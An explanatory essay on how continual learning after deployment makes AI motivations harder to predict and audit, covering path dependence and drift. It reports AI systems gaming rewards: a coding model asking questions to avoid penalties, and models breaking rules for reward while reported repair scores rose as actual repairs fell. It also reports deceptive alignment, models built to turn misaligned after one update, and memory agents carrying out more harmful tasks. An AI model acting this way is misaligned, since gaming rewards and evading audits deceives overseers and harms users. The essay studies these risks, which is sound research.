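# How continual learning affects the predictability and auditability of AI motivations

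## What continual learning is, and what it means for an AI to have motivations

Continual learning means that an AI system keeps changing while people are using it, in ways that last and alter its later behaviour. These changes can include new values for the model's weights, a saved memory or an edited file of instructions. Most safety testing of language models assumes that the system won't change in these ways. The developer finishes training the model, tests it and releases it, and people treat the test results as a description of the product. If the system keeps changing after release, its motivations may change too, so a test of its motivations in January could be a poor guide to its motivations in June.

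### Training, release and testing

A large language model is a neural network: a very long list of numbers, the weights, that together turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the word (or fragment of a word) that actually came next gets a higher probability. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, write the quantity that this training pushes down as

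L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

which is the average surprise per fragment over a text of T fragments. Nothing in the formula mentions helpfulness, or any other goal in the world. What comes out is a base model, good at continuing text and not much use for following instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, puts the length of this stage at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

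Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent (a system that plans and acts with tools). It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants, such as code that works, and penalises others. Developers also use post-training to try to instil good conduct. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then save the weights. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint, and it can be tested, compared with another or restored.

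In the standard picture, the released checkpoint then stays fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that current evaluations depend on this. A fixed model gives the same distribution of outputs to the same input, regardless of who asks or when, so the results of a benchmark or of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) on one copy apply to all copies. Monitors that watch a model in use also depend on it staying fixed, because developers calibrate them on the released checkpoint. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* argues that many alignment methods also assume a single static model.

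"Continual learning" also has an older sense, in which a network trains on a sequence of tasks one at a time, each with its own data, and has to keep the total error over all of them low. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on old tasks as the network trains on new ones. Research in this tradition mostly measures whether a system keeps its abilities, but a system could keep its abilities while its aims change.

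### Four levels, and one coding assistant

Suppose a payroll software firm starts using a coding assistant in January, and its programmers use it every day until the end of June. In the first week, a programmer tells it not to edit the date-handling module, because an edit there once produced wrong payslips. What remains of that correction in June depends on how the assistant learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish four cases.

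If the system is frozen, nothing remains. Each request stands by itself, and the programmer has to repeat the warning every time it matters.

An in-context system keeps the warning in its context window, the text that the model reads before it answers. It leaves the module alone for the rest of the afternoon, but the next morning a new session begins without the warning.

A storage-based system writes the warning to a file or database outside the model and reads it back in later sessions. By June the store might hold several hundred notes, some written by programmers and some by the assistant, and a few of them might be out of date. The model's weights are still the same as in January.

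In a parameter-based system, the weights change in response to what happened at the firm, so nobody can open a file in June and find the line about date handling. The system may tend to avoid that module, all old-looking code, or any edit that resembles one a programmer once disliked. It is hard to tell which from the correction alone.

Products can combine these levels. The in-context level only just meets the definition of continual learning, because its changes are lost when the session ends. But persistence is a matter of degree, and a session that ran for all six months would matter as much as a memory file.

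Pacchiardi and colleagues use a single variable, *z*, for the internal state that experience can change at any of the levels. It covers earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and settings. After each turn of each session the system has some state *z*, and its answer to an input *x* is a random draw from a distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends on *x* alone. In the payroll firm, *z* differs between January and June, so the same request may get a different kind of answer in each month.

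Nobody can evaluate *z* directly, because it has too many dimensions and most of them correspond to nothing we could name. We therefore use a far smaller summary, the behavioural profile *b*, much as psychologists describe people by their traits instead of by everything that ever happened to them. The profile consists of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do under given conditions, such as refusing, admitting a failed test, or asking before deleting). It leaves out some things that matter, such as particular facts (a password the assistant saw in March, for example) and the assistant's tools and permissions. An assistant that gains permission to deploy code in April can do more harm in May even if its profile hasn't changed.

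### Bounded, legible, shared

How much this should worry an auditor depends on the kind of update. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws three distinctions, all matters of degree. An update is bounded if it cannot move the system more than a set distance from a tested checkpoint, and unbounded otherwise. It is legible if a person or a monitoring program can read its content, as with a note in plain language, and inscrutable otherwise. It may also stay with one copy or pass to many. The essay rates the risks as much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable, and more severe still when copies share memories that nobody can read.

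Text files are legible, so someone at the payroll firm can open the notes and delete a bad one. It is less clear how bounded their effects are. According to *How Claude remembers your project*, documentation from the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes to itself in each session. This limits the amount of text but not the change in behaviour, since a single line could state that the firm has waived its security reviews. Changes stored in text are reversible, because deleting the file restores the system that the developer tested. Changes to weights are usually inscrutable, though researchers may learn to interpret some of them. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* predicts that future systems will store some memories in text and others in weights.

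### What is in use in late 2026

Storage-based learning is now common. Claude Code reads instruction files that programmers write, loads skills (stored written procedures) when a task needs them, and keeps an automatic memory, on by default, in which the model decides what to note. ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. At first it mostly saved what users told it to save. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that composes memories from many past conversations, and its *Dreaming* describes a stronger version that began rolling out in 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories. The updates apply to individual accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) specify in an October entry that two accounts on one phone keep separate memories.

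Shared updates are also becoming available. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced, as a research preview, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, identifies patterns and rewrites the agents' memory, pooling lessons across agents. The customer chooses whether a person reviews the changes first. Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests, and gains like that give companies a clear commercial reason to adopt the process.

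Weight updates from live use exist in a narrower form. Cursor retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours from collecting the interactions to releasing a new checkpoint, with a round of tests just before release. In one comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new version releases out of their main subject, so Composer is a borderline case in their scheme. It counts as continual learning by the definition above because the changes persist and come from deployment.

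According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use as of early 2026. That would include a model that rewrites its own weights separately for each user as it works. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise describe weight changes after deployment as a research topic.

### Motivation, and what it is not

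An AI system's motivations are whatever inside it explains what it aims at across situations, including untested ones. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings or is conscious. The motivations may turn out to be a collection of habits triggered by different prompts rather than a coherent set of goals.

Motivation is easy to distinguish from capability. An assistant that could write malware but never does has the capability without the aim. Motivation is harder to distinguish from instructions. "Run the tests before committing", in a project file, is an instruction. Anthropic describes such files as context, not enforced configuration, and a firm that needs to block an action whatever the model decides has to use a separate program. The instruction works only because the model already tends to follow such files, and that tendency is closer to motivation than the text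 itself is. But suppose an assistant writes its own notes, reads them at the start of every session, and the notes come to determine what it pursues across many kinds of tasks. By the definition, those notes are part of its motivation, because deleting them would change what it aims at.

Propensity is the concept people most often confuse with motivation, because propensity is what tests measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses "disposition" for much the same thing, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Propensities are evidence about an AI's motivations, but they don't prove what those motivations are.

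In a thousand test cases with ambiguous requests, assistants A and B both always ask a question before they touch any code. In A, training has produced something that tracks what the programmer meant, and A asks in order to find out. In B, training has produced something that tracks the risk of a bad score, and asking is safe because nobody scores code that hasn't been written. When a request is clear but difficult, A writes the code, while B asks another question. Adding such cases to the test would distinguish A from B, but another assistant could differ from A only in cases the test still leaves out, and no finite list of cases can rule out every such assistant.

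Cursor encountered something close to B. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write, so training pushed the model to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. They describe the model as recognising that it could escape punishment. But they report observing only its behaviour, and a habit of asking before large changes, without any such recognition, would have produced the same decline.

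### The argument in four premises

An audit is an examination meant to establish what a system is motivated to do, by testing its behaviour, inspecting its internals or reading its records. The case against relying on one for long runs as follows:

1. Updates continue after the audit.
2. Updates can change motivations.
3. Which change occurs depends on a history that nobody knows in advance.
4. Tests of present behaviour do not reveal everything about motivation.

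So audits and forecasts of motivation lose validity with time.

The first premise is true of memory in today's products and of weights in a few of them. In support of the second, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so updates that overwrite other learning can overwrite safety training too. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety training. This is evidence of drift, a gradual, unintended change in propensities over a series of updates, but concluding that motivations have changed requires a further inference. Reflection might also change motivations. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI alignment, uses "value systematization" to mean coming to treat one's earlier values as special cases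 of a simpler and broader value, and an agent with a memory could keep the result. However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that better character training, which is post-training aimed at a stable set of values, will become hard to override.

The third premise is about path dependence, which means that the final system depends on the order and details of its training as well as the content of the training data. In January the payroll firm's bugs, quarrels and corrections have not happened yet, and the assistant's own output will influence what the programmers ask next. An evaluator could invent six months of memories, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* doubts that invented memories would contain the chains of cause and effect that build up in real use. An attractor is a state that a changing system moves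 towards from many different starting points. If a system had only one attractor, its long-run behaviour could be predicted without knowing its past. Pacchiardi and colleagues think it plausible that there are several attractors, and that the system is highly sensitive to small differences. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output, is relevant because the starting point eventually stops affecting some chains but not others.

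Without the fourth premise, auditing again in June would be a simple remedy. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that this can fail when the auditor sees only a model's responses, because a model can look completely aligned and become misaligned after one harmless training update. The paper also presents models built to behave this way, which show that the problem is possible but not how often it arises unintentionally. Such a model carries an imprint, meaning a trace of earlier training that does not show in its current behaviour but affects how it responds to further training.

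The argument doesn't establish how quickly an audit goes out of date. An audit might be outdated in a week or hold up well for a year, depending largely on the kind of update. If updates are tightly bounded, the second premise barely applies. If they are legible, an auditor can read the history as it accumulates instead of having to guess it in January. Frequent testing also helps. Cursor already tests every new checkpoint, but the only test suite that Jackson and colleagues name, CursorBench, checks whether a model has become worse at coding.

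## Path dependence: whether the order of training decides the goals

People who argue against relying on a single audit assume that the outcome of continual learning depends on a history nobody knows in advance. This is a claim about path dependence, a term that writers on AI use for at least three things: sensitivity to the random seed, sensitivity to the order of the data, and feedback between a system's behaviour and its later training. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

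A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting values of the weights. Training is sensitive to the seed if changing only the seed produces a model that behaves differently. It is sensitive to order if the same examples in a different sequence produce a different model, for example if teaching caution before coding has a different result from teaching coding first.

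With feedback, the system's behavior changes what it learns from next. Suppose two copies of the payroll firm's coding assistant start with identical weights, and in January one happens to get a date calculation wrong. Its programmers stop giving it date work, so it gets no more corrections about dates, while the other copy gets them every week. By June the two have learned from different data.

Developers can measure sensitivity to seed and order before release by training several times and comparing the results. They can't do this for feedback, in which the model's behavior affects its later training data, because that data doesn't exist yet. Pretraining has no such feedback, since the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Reinforcement learning does, because the model trains on its own attempts, but the developer chooses the problems and the scoring rule beforehand and can repeat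 the whole run. In continual learning, the feedback also passes through users, shared files and other programs, which all react to the system, and nobody can rerun the firm's last six months to see how they would have reacted to a different model.

Feedback can make copies of an assistant diverge or converge. If programmers complain whenever any copy edits the date module, every copy will move towards leaving it alone. Mathematicians study both possibilities with urn models, in which each draw changes the odds of the next.

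### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show an order effect. Given an input (x₁, x₂), it answers w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights start at (0, 0). Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and here it runs on one task until the error is gone before it starts on the next. In a model this simple every nudge points along the input, so a whole stage of training shifts the weights by

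(target − current answer) / (x₁² + x₂²) × (x₁, x₂)

Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 2.

If A comes first, the weights move to (1, 0). The model then answers B's input with 1, which is one too low, so training on B adds 0.5 to each weight and ends at (1.5, 0.5). If B comes first, the weights move to (1, 1). The model then already gives the correct answer of 1 on A's input, so training on A doesn't change the weights.

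| | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after both tasks | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Answer to B's input, (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Answer to A's input, (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Answer to the new input (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weights after a third task: input (0, 1), target 0 | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Answer to B's input after the third task | 1.5 | 1 |

An auditor who tests only B's input will find no difference between the two models. They differ on (0, 1), which neither was trained on, and on A's input, which the A-then-B model has partly forgotten. Training on the third task changes only the second weight, and the models then agree on (0, 1) but disagree on B's input. Real language models can behave like this too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that checkpoints matched on instruction following, refusal and capability still diverged after an identical further update.

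The order effect depends on the trainer not returning to task A after training on B. If the trainer keeps alternating between them, the weights settle at (1, 1) whichever task came first, because no other pair satisfies both. The effect also depends on the tasks having overlapping inputs. Tasks with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) use separate weights, so their order makes no difference. Developers can reduce the order effect within a training stage by mixing and repeating the data, but a correction made in deployment may happen only once.

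Suppose that in the same example, users object to the answer to (0, 1) only when it is above 0.8. The B-then-A model answers 1, so users object, and training on the third task moves it to (1, 0). The A-then-B model answers 0.5, so nobody objects and it stays at (1.5, 0.5). The order of A and B therefore determines what data each model gets.

### Two ways to reason about goals

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, contrasted high and low path dependence in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it is trying to look aligned, so nobody can tell it from a well-meaning model by its behaviour during training. Whether training produces one or the other depends on its inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

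Path dependence is high when training runs can end at very different models depending on the route they take, and low when similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. Hubinger treated these as the ends of a continuum and said that other combinations were possible.

How we would predict a model's goal depends on whether path dependence is high or low. The two coding assistants both ask questions before touching any code, one to find out what the programmer meant and the other because asking never earns a bad score. If path dependence is high, we would follow the stages of training to see which motive the model picked up first, how much each further change would improve its score, and how many changes it would need to switch to the other motive. If path dependence is low, we could ignore the stages and ask only which of the two finished solutions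 training favours, for instance because it is simpler.

Hubinger and Hebbar (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, proposed mechanisms for both high and low path dependence. It could be high because an early habit that already handles a task leaves little error to train an alternative. Some abilities need several parts that are useless alone, so training may reach them from some starting points and not from others. A model may also settle into one of several stable ways of dividing up a problem. Path dependence could be low because a sudden reorganisation late in training wipes out the early circuits (working parts of the network), or because the data leave only one good solution. With billions of weights, there may also nearly always be an easy route from one solution to a better one.

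High path dependence helps some audits because properties formed early tend to survive, so auditors can learn a lot about the finished model by checking it midway through training. Under low path dependence, a late reorganisation can destroy a safety property that had looked stable. But high path dependence also means that one laboratory's result may not apply at another laboratory with a slightly different procedure. Hubinger and Hebbar therefore distinguished how well the middle of a run predicts its end from how well one run predicts another. They left open whether good predictability of one kind comes with poor predictability of the other. For the payroll firm, a January audit might remain accurate for its own assistant but provide very little information about the copy at the firm next door.

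### Early evidence

In 2022, the evidence for high path dependence came mainly from repeated training runs. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times on the same data and found that the resulting models sometimes generalised in completely different ways. Reinforcement learning runs with otherwise identical settings could succeed with one random seed and fail with another.

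The evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which a small network learning arithmetic makes no useful progress for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. Chris Mingard and colleagues also compared gradient descent with drawing random weights repeatedly until a set fits the data. The two methods had similar probabilities of reaching any given solution, suggesting that the path training takes has little effect on the result. A commenter on Hubinger and Hebbar's post added that models of many sizes form induction heads, circuits that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, at around the same point in training. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

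Carlsmith (2023) pointed out in *Scheming AIs* that much of this evidence does not bear on order. The BERT runs show that the starting weights matter, but Mingard's procedure would also give a different model on each random draw, so the BERT result is compatible with the evidence against path dependence. Grokking shows that a network can converge on one algorithm, but the order of learning might still decide which one. Carlsmith declined to assume that the various kinds of path dependence occur together. He guessed that the path matters, though he didn't investigate the question in detail. One reason to think it matters is that gradient descent builds a model in small steps, and evolution, which also works in small steps, seems to have had great trouble reaching some designs, such as wheels.

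### Later experiments on the order of stages

More recently, *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changed the order of training stages. It trained a small model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every fragment of them. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 38.5% on tests of mathematics and science, and distillation then lowered its score to 28.4%. When distillation came first and reinforcement learning second, the runs finished between 38.5% and 43.1%. The gap is large, but the two datasets also changed places, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the order of the methods.

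Acikgoz and colleagues explain this result by noting that both methods train on the current model's own outputs, so an earlier stage changes both the weights and the data the next stage will use. Ordinary post-training therefore already contains feedback that produces an order effect. However, they measured accuracy, and a model can get worse at algebra without any change in its aims.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to values in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained models of 7 to 8 billion weights on American survey questions, with answers that followed the majority views of different social groups in fixed proportions. After fine-tuning the models on examples, they applied direct preference optimization (DPO) and GRPO in both orders. DPO raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. GRPO, a form of reinforcement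 learning, samples several answers from the model and reinforces those with better rewards. The models exaggerated the imbalance in the data least when GRPO came last, and more strongly when DPO came last.

Liu and colleagues conclude that order matters. But in this comparison the earlier stages used balanced data and only the last stage used lopsided data, so swapping the methods also changed which method was applied to the lopsided data. The result may depend as much on the methods themselves as on their order.

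In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Liu and colleagues made eleven checkpoints of one model, whose agreement with the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 99%, and gave them all the same range of further training. Earlier training hardly mattered after a second round of fine-tuning on examples, as every checkpoint reached an even balance when between 40% and 60% of the new examples came from one side. DPO on balanced data left each checkpoint close to where it had started, and an extreme checkpoint needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach an even balance. In training sequences that included GRPO, some checkpoints never reached an even balance with any mixture of data.

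So the same model can depend very little on its training history under one training method and heavily under another. This fits a suggestion in the comments on Hubinger and Hebbar's post that path dependence is a property of particular training processes rather than of the world as a whole. If so, developers could choose a process partly for how much history it preserves.

### When order makes no difference

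In one theoretical case, the order of training makes no difference. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that trains on several sources of preference data, one after another, using a family of methods that includes DPO. At each stage, the training objective depends only on how far the model has moved from a reference model, which is the model as it stood when the stage began.

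Suppose every stage reaches its exact optimum. Then source *i* adds a fixed score fᵢ(x, y) to the log-probability of answer y to prompt x, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to that prompt. The score depends on the source and not on the model that training started from. After a set S of sources, the probability of an answer is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( Σ fᵢ(x, y) ), summing over the sources i in S

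where π₀ is the original model. A sum comes out the same in any order, so the final model does too.

This is consistent with the two-weight example, where order mattered because each task set a target for the answer, so the size of the move depended on where the model already was. Order stops mattering if each task instead adds a fixed amount. Suppose task A raises the model's answer to the input (1, 0) by 1, and task B raises its answer to the input (1, 1) by 2. A then B moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 1), and B then A moves them from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 1). The same distinction would explain what Liu and colleagues saw. Balanced preference data adds roughly nothing, so DPO leaves an old leaning in place, whereas fine-tuning on examples sets a new target and overwrites it.

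In the formula above, every source has a permanent effect on the model, so order-independence is not the same as forgetting. Predicting the final model would still require knowing everything it was trained on, but not the order.

The theorem assumes that training reaches an exact optimum at every stage and that each data source determines the relative score of every possible answer to every prompt. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of these prompts and answers. This limits how much the theorem can reassure an auditor, because hidden differences in motivation are most likely to show in situations the data never covered. The theorem also requires the data sources to be fixed beforehand, so it doesn't cover feedback.

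Tamine and colleagues tested how well the result holds in ordinary, finite training. They used four small models, the smallest with 135 million weights, and split one preference dataset into nine sources. They trained the models on groups of three, six and nine sources, using three different orders for each group, then measured how strongly each model preferred the better answer in 512 held-out pairs. For comparison, they repeated one of the orders with different seeds. Changing the order never made more than twice as much difference as changing the seed. A similar test with DPO on two of the models gave much the same result.

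They also used the smallest model to compare training source by source with training on all the data at once. The resulting models ranked the two answers differently in 1.3% of pairs with three sources and 3.0% with nine. These low rates count in favour of stability, but they rise with the number of sources, and a deployed system might go through hundreds of updates. The nine sources also came from a single dataset with a common scoring scheme, so they probably didn't conflict much.

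Objectives that conflict can interfere badly with each other. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, trained a version of Llama 3 for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. With plain DPO, the model ended with a harmless rate of 52.7%, not far above the 46.7% it had before the first stage. When they confined each new update to directions in the weights that had little effect on the earlier objectives, the rate was 87.3%, with almost no difference in helpfulness. They ran this comparison in only one order, so it shows interference between stages but not whether a different order would have changed the result.

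Giving each training stage its own weights can also remove the order effect, as in the two-weight model. In *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025), each stage of fine-tuning changed only its own adapter, a small block of added weights. Final scores on both tasks stayed within 0.2 points whether the model trained on question answering first, summarisation first, or the two interleaved. These tests measured skills, and motivations would be harder to separate this way because a tendency such as honesty has to operate in every task.

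### Goals already come from a sequence

A frozen model's goals also depend on its training history, because ordinary training has many stages. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models of 3 to 8 billion weights at intervals during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on contested topics and classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on examples set the models' stances, often very early. In one Llama 3 model, fine-tuning on real chat logs raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of the stage. Fine-tuning the same model on a different set of examples instead made it more supportive of immigration.

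Preference training afterwards usually changed less, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values, so the later stage provided little signal for changing them. When they built a dataset with a clear contrast in values, preference training did change the models' stances. The smaller changes with standard datasets therefore do not by themselves show that early stages have a special influence on values.

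The effects of pretraining can also persist through later training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining data included favourable text about AI remained better aligned than the baselines after identical post-training with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

Even when the last training stage leaves two models with the same measured preference, their earlier training can affect how easily that preference changes. Liu and colleagues took models that all leaned Democratic after two stages and instructed them to ignore their earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. On average, this flipped 39% of the Democratic answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, 14% in those that had already leaned Democratic, and only 2% in those that had leaned Republican. Retraining, however, changed models that had once leaned Republican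 more easily. Among models with three stages, further fine-tuning on Republican answers flipped 83% of the answers in those models, compared with 28% in models that had leaned Democratic throughout. These figures are averages over checkpoints of one model on one set of questions.

Training before release also shapes a model's goals in stages, so continual learning differs in who controls the sequence. Before release, a laboratory chooses the stages, can repeat them in a different order to compare the results, and tests the final checkpoint before copying it to all users. After release, each copy may go through its own sequence, which has no last stage and uses data that depends partly on what that copy has done.

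Someone at Hubinger's talk asked whether his analysis covered this kind of learning. He replied that the situation basically doesn't change, because everything up to the point where the model first has a chance to do something catastrophic can be counted as training. That works for his question, which was whether a deceptive model could emerge at all, but it helps much less with forecasting what a particular system will want. Even under low path dependence, where training always reaches the same solution for a given set of data, a forecaster still has to know what the data will be.

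## Drift: how ordinary updates change what a model tends to do

Between January and June, the payroll firm's assistant learns mostly from ordinary work, such as bug reports, failing tests and corrections to payslip code. Nobody at the firm is trying to change how readily it refuses a dangerous request or admits that a test has failed, but those tendencies may drift anyway.

Drift differs from forgetting, which is a loss of capability. An assistant that can no longer write a database query has forgotten, while one that still writes good queries but has stopped warning about unsafe ones has drifted. Deliberate retraining can change a propensity just as much, but whoever chose the change knows to test for it. Drift also differs from a sudden change of character, which comes from one small batch of training rather than a long series of updates. The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp.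 For example, a model that stops refusing harmful requests may have become more willing to help with them, or just worse at recognising them.

### What training on mathematics does to everything else

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on ordinary work changes a model. They further trained four already alignment-trained Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on either mathematics or programming. Before and after this training, they tested 15 aspects of alignment in six groups: safety (such as refusing harmful requests), factuality, stability of opinions, social harm, controllability (such as accepting correction and not seeking power) and instruction following.

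The models learned the tasks in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's own solutions are correct. Testing four models on 15 measures gave 60 results for each method, each averaged over the two tasks.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
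| Results that shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Results equivalent to the starting model, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

Fine-tuning changed controllability and safety the most, and it also changed factuality a good deal. Of the 60 results, 28 improved and 30 got worse, with changes ranging from a 26-point drop to an 18-point gain. An auditor who looks only at an overall score could miss these changes, because the gains and losses would largely cancel out.

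The changes mostly grew as fine-tuning continued. In one model learning mathematics, instruction following had fallen 7.39 points by the first check and 11.83 by the end. Some measures, including sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the evidence), got worse early and then partly recovered. Elcock and colleagues doubt that stopping early would help much, because a lot of drift can appear by the time the model has learned the task.

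They also recorded the models' internal activity on two contrasting kinds of text for each of seven concepts, such as refusal or power-seeking. They measured the distance between the average activity for each kind, then divided it by the same distance in the original model. A ratio below 1 means that the model separates the two kinds of text less sharply than before. Fine-tuning lowered the ratio for several concepts, while reinforcement learning mostly changed it little. The drift is more than a change in surface wording, since changes in this internal distance tracked changes in behaviour across the trained checkpoints. Ignoring sign, the correlations ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AIs to 0.95 for power-seeking.

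### Why reinforcement learning moved the models less

Part of the reason may be anchoring, which means penalising a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ new(z) · log( new(z) / old(z) )

where the sum runs over possible outputs z, and new(z) and old(z) are the probabilities that the two versions give to each. The trainer adds β × D to the quantity that training pushes down, so a larger β holds the model closer to the old one. When Elcock and colleagues added this penalty to fine-tuning in two of the models, average drift fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 points with β at 0.5. The penalty pulls back good changes along with bad ones.

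Anchoring probably isn't the whole explanation. The reinforcement learning runs used a β of only 0.005, and fine-tuning with a β ten times as large still drifted by 4.26 points. The two β values are only roughly comparable, because each method weighs β against a different objective. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own answers instead of someone else's, and these runs took smaller steps, with a learning rate two to four times lower. Each combination of model, method and task had a single run, so the experiment shows that the two training setups produce different amounts of drift but doesn't isolate which difference between them is responsible.

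The choice of anchor also matters when updates never stop. Suppose the January assistant asks before deleting a file 90% of the time. Moving to 50% in one update gives a divergence of 0.51. Moving there in four updates of ten percentage points each, with the previous version as the anchor every time, gives divergences that add up to only 0.12. A penalty that would limit the change in a single update might therefore allow the same change over several updates, unless the trainer keeps the January checkpoint as the anchor.

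### When the reward favours the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning can still cause drift if the reward favours something nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example, ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin", to the training for "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could once choose. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

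The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures also rose without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer and describes a feedback loop in which the model's answers, including some that mentioned goblins, went into later fine-tuning data. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

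This drift happened across releases, not through learning in deployment, and OpenAI had the rewards and training data to search through. OpenAI could also track the drift by counting a word, whereas a slight drop in a model's willingness to admit mistakes has no such keyword.

The developer loses much of this control in deployment, because customers choose the system's jobs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares deployment to a further stage of post-training in which the new objective is to do well at whatever job the system has. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. If the payroll firm judges its assistant by how many tickets it closes, switching off a troublesome test will sometimes count as success.

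Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks with this kind of conflict and trained a model of 4 billion weights on them. In each task, the model can finish the work within the stated rules, but

best reward within the rules < best reward outside them.

In one task, the model has a fixed allowance of calls to an outside service, and calls beyond the allowance produce more useful output. Training on the task reward increased both the real work done and the number of violations that earned more reward. In a software repair task, the reported score neared its maximum while actual repairs declined. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict between the reward and the rules, the rate of reward-increasing violations on the outside-service task reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

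This limits what we can infer about deployment from the small shifts in Elcock and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. Those runs rewarded correct mathematics and working programs, and nothing in the tasks rewarded the model for breaking a rule. Shen also found that subtracting a fixed penalty for any violation worked quite well. In theory, the penalty has to exceed the gap between the two sides of the inequality. On 32 new tasks in which the evidence changed along the way, both a model trained with the penalty and a model trained on task reward alone completed all of the work, but the first did so without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the second. However, Shen's environments recorded every violation automatically, and most workplaces have no comparable system.

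### Agents that learn from their own experience

A model can drift without any change to its weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models a memory that stored lessons from past tasks and supplied the most relevant ones for each new task. The agents learned only from harmless tasks. When they then faced harmful requests, every model carried out more of them than before.

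Longer prompts can make models less careful, so Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that four of the models carried out.

| | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
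| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

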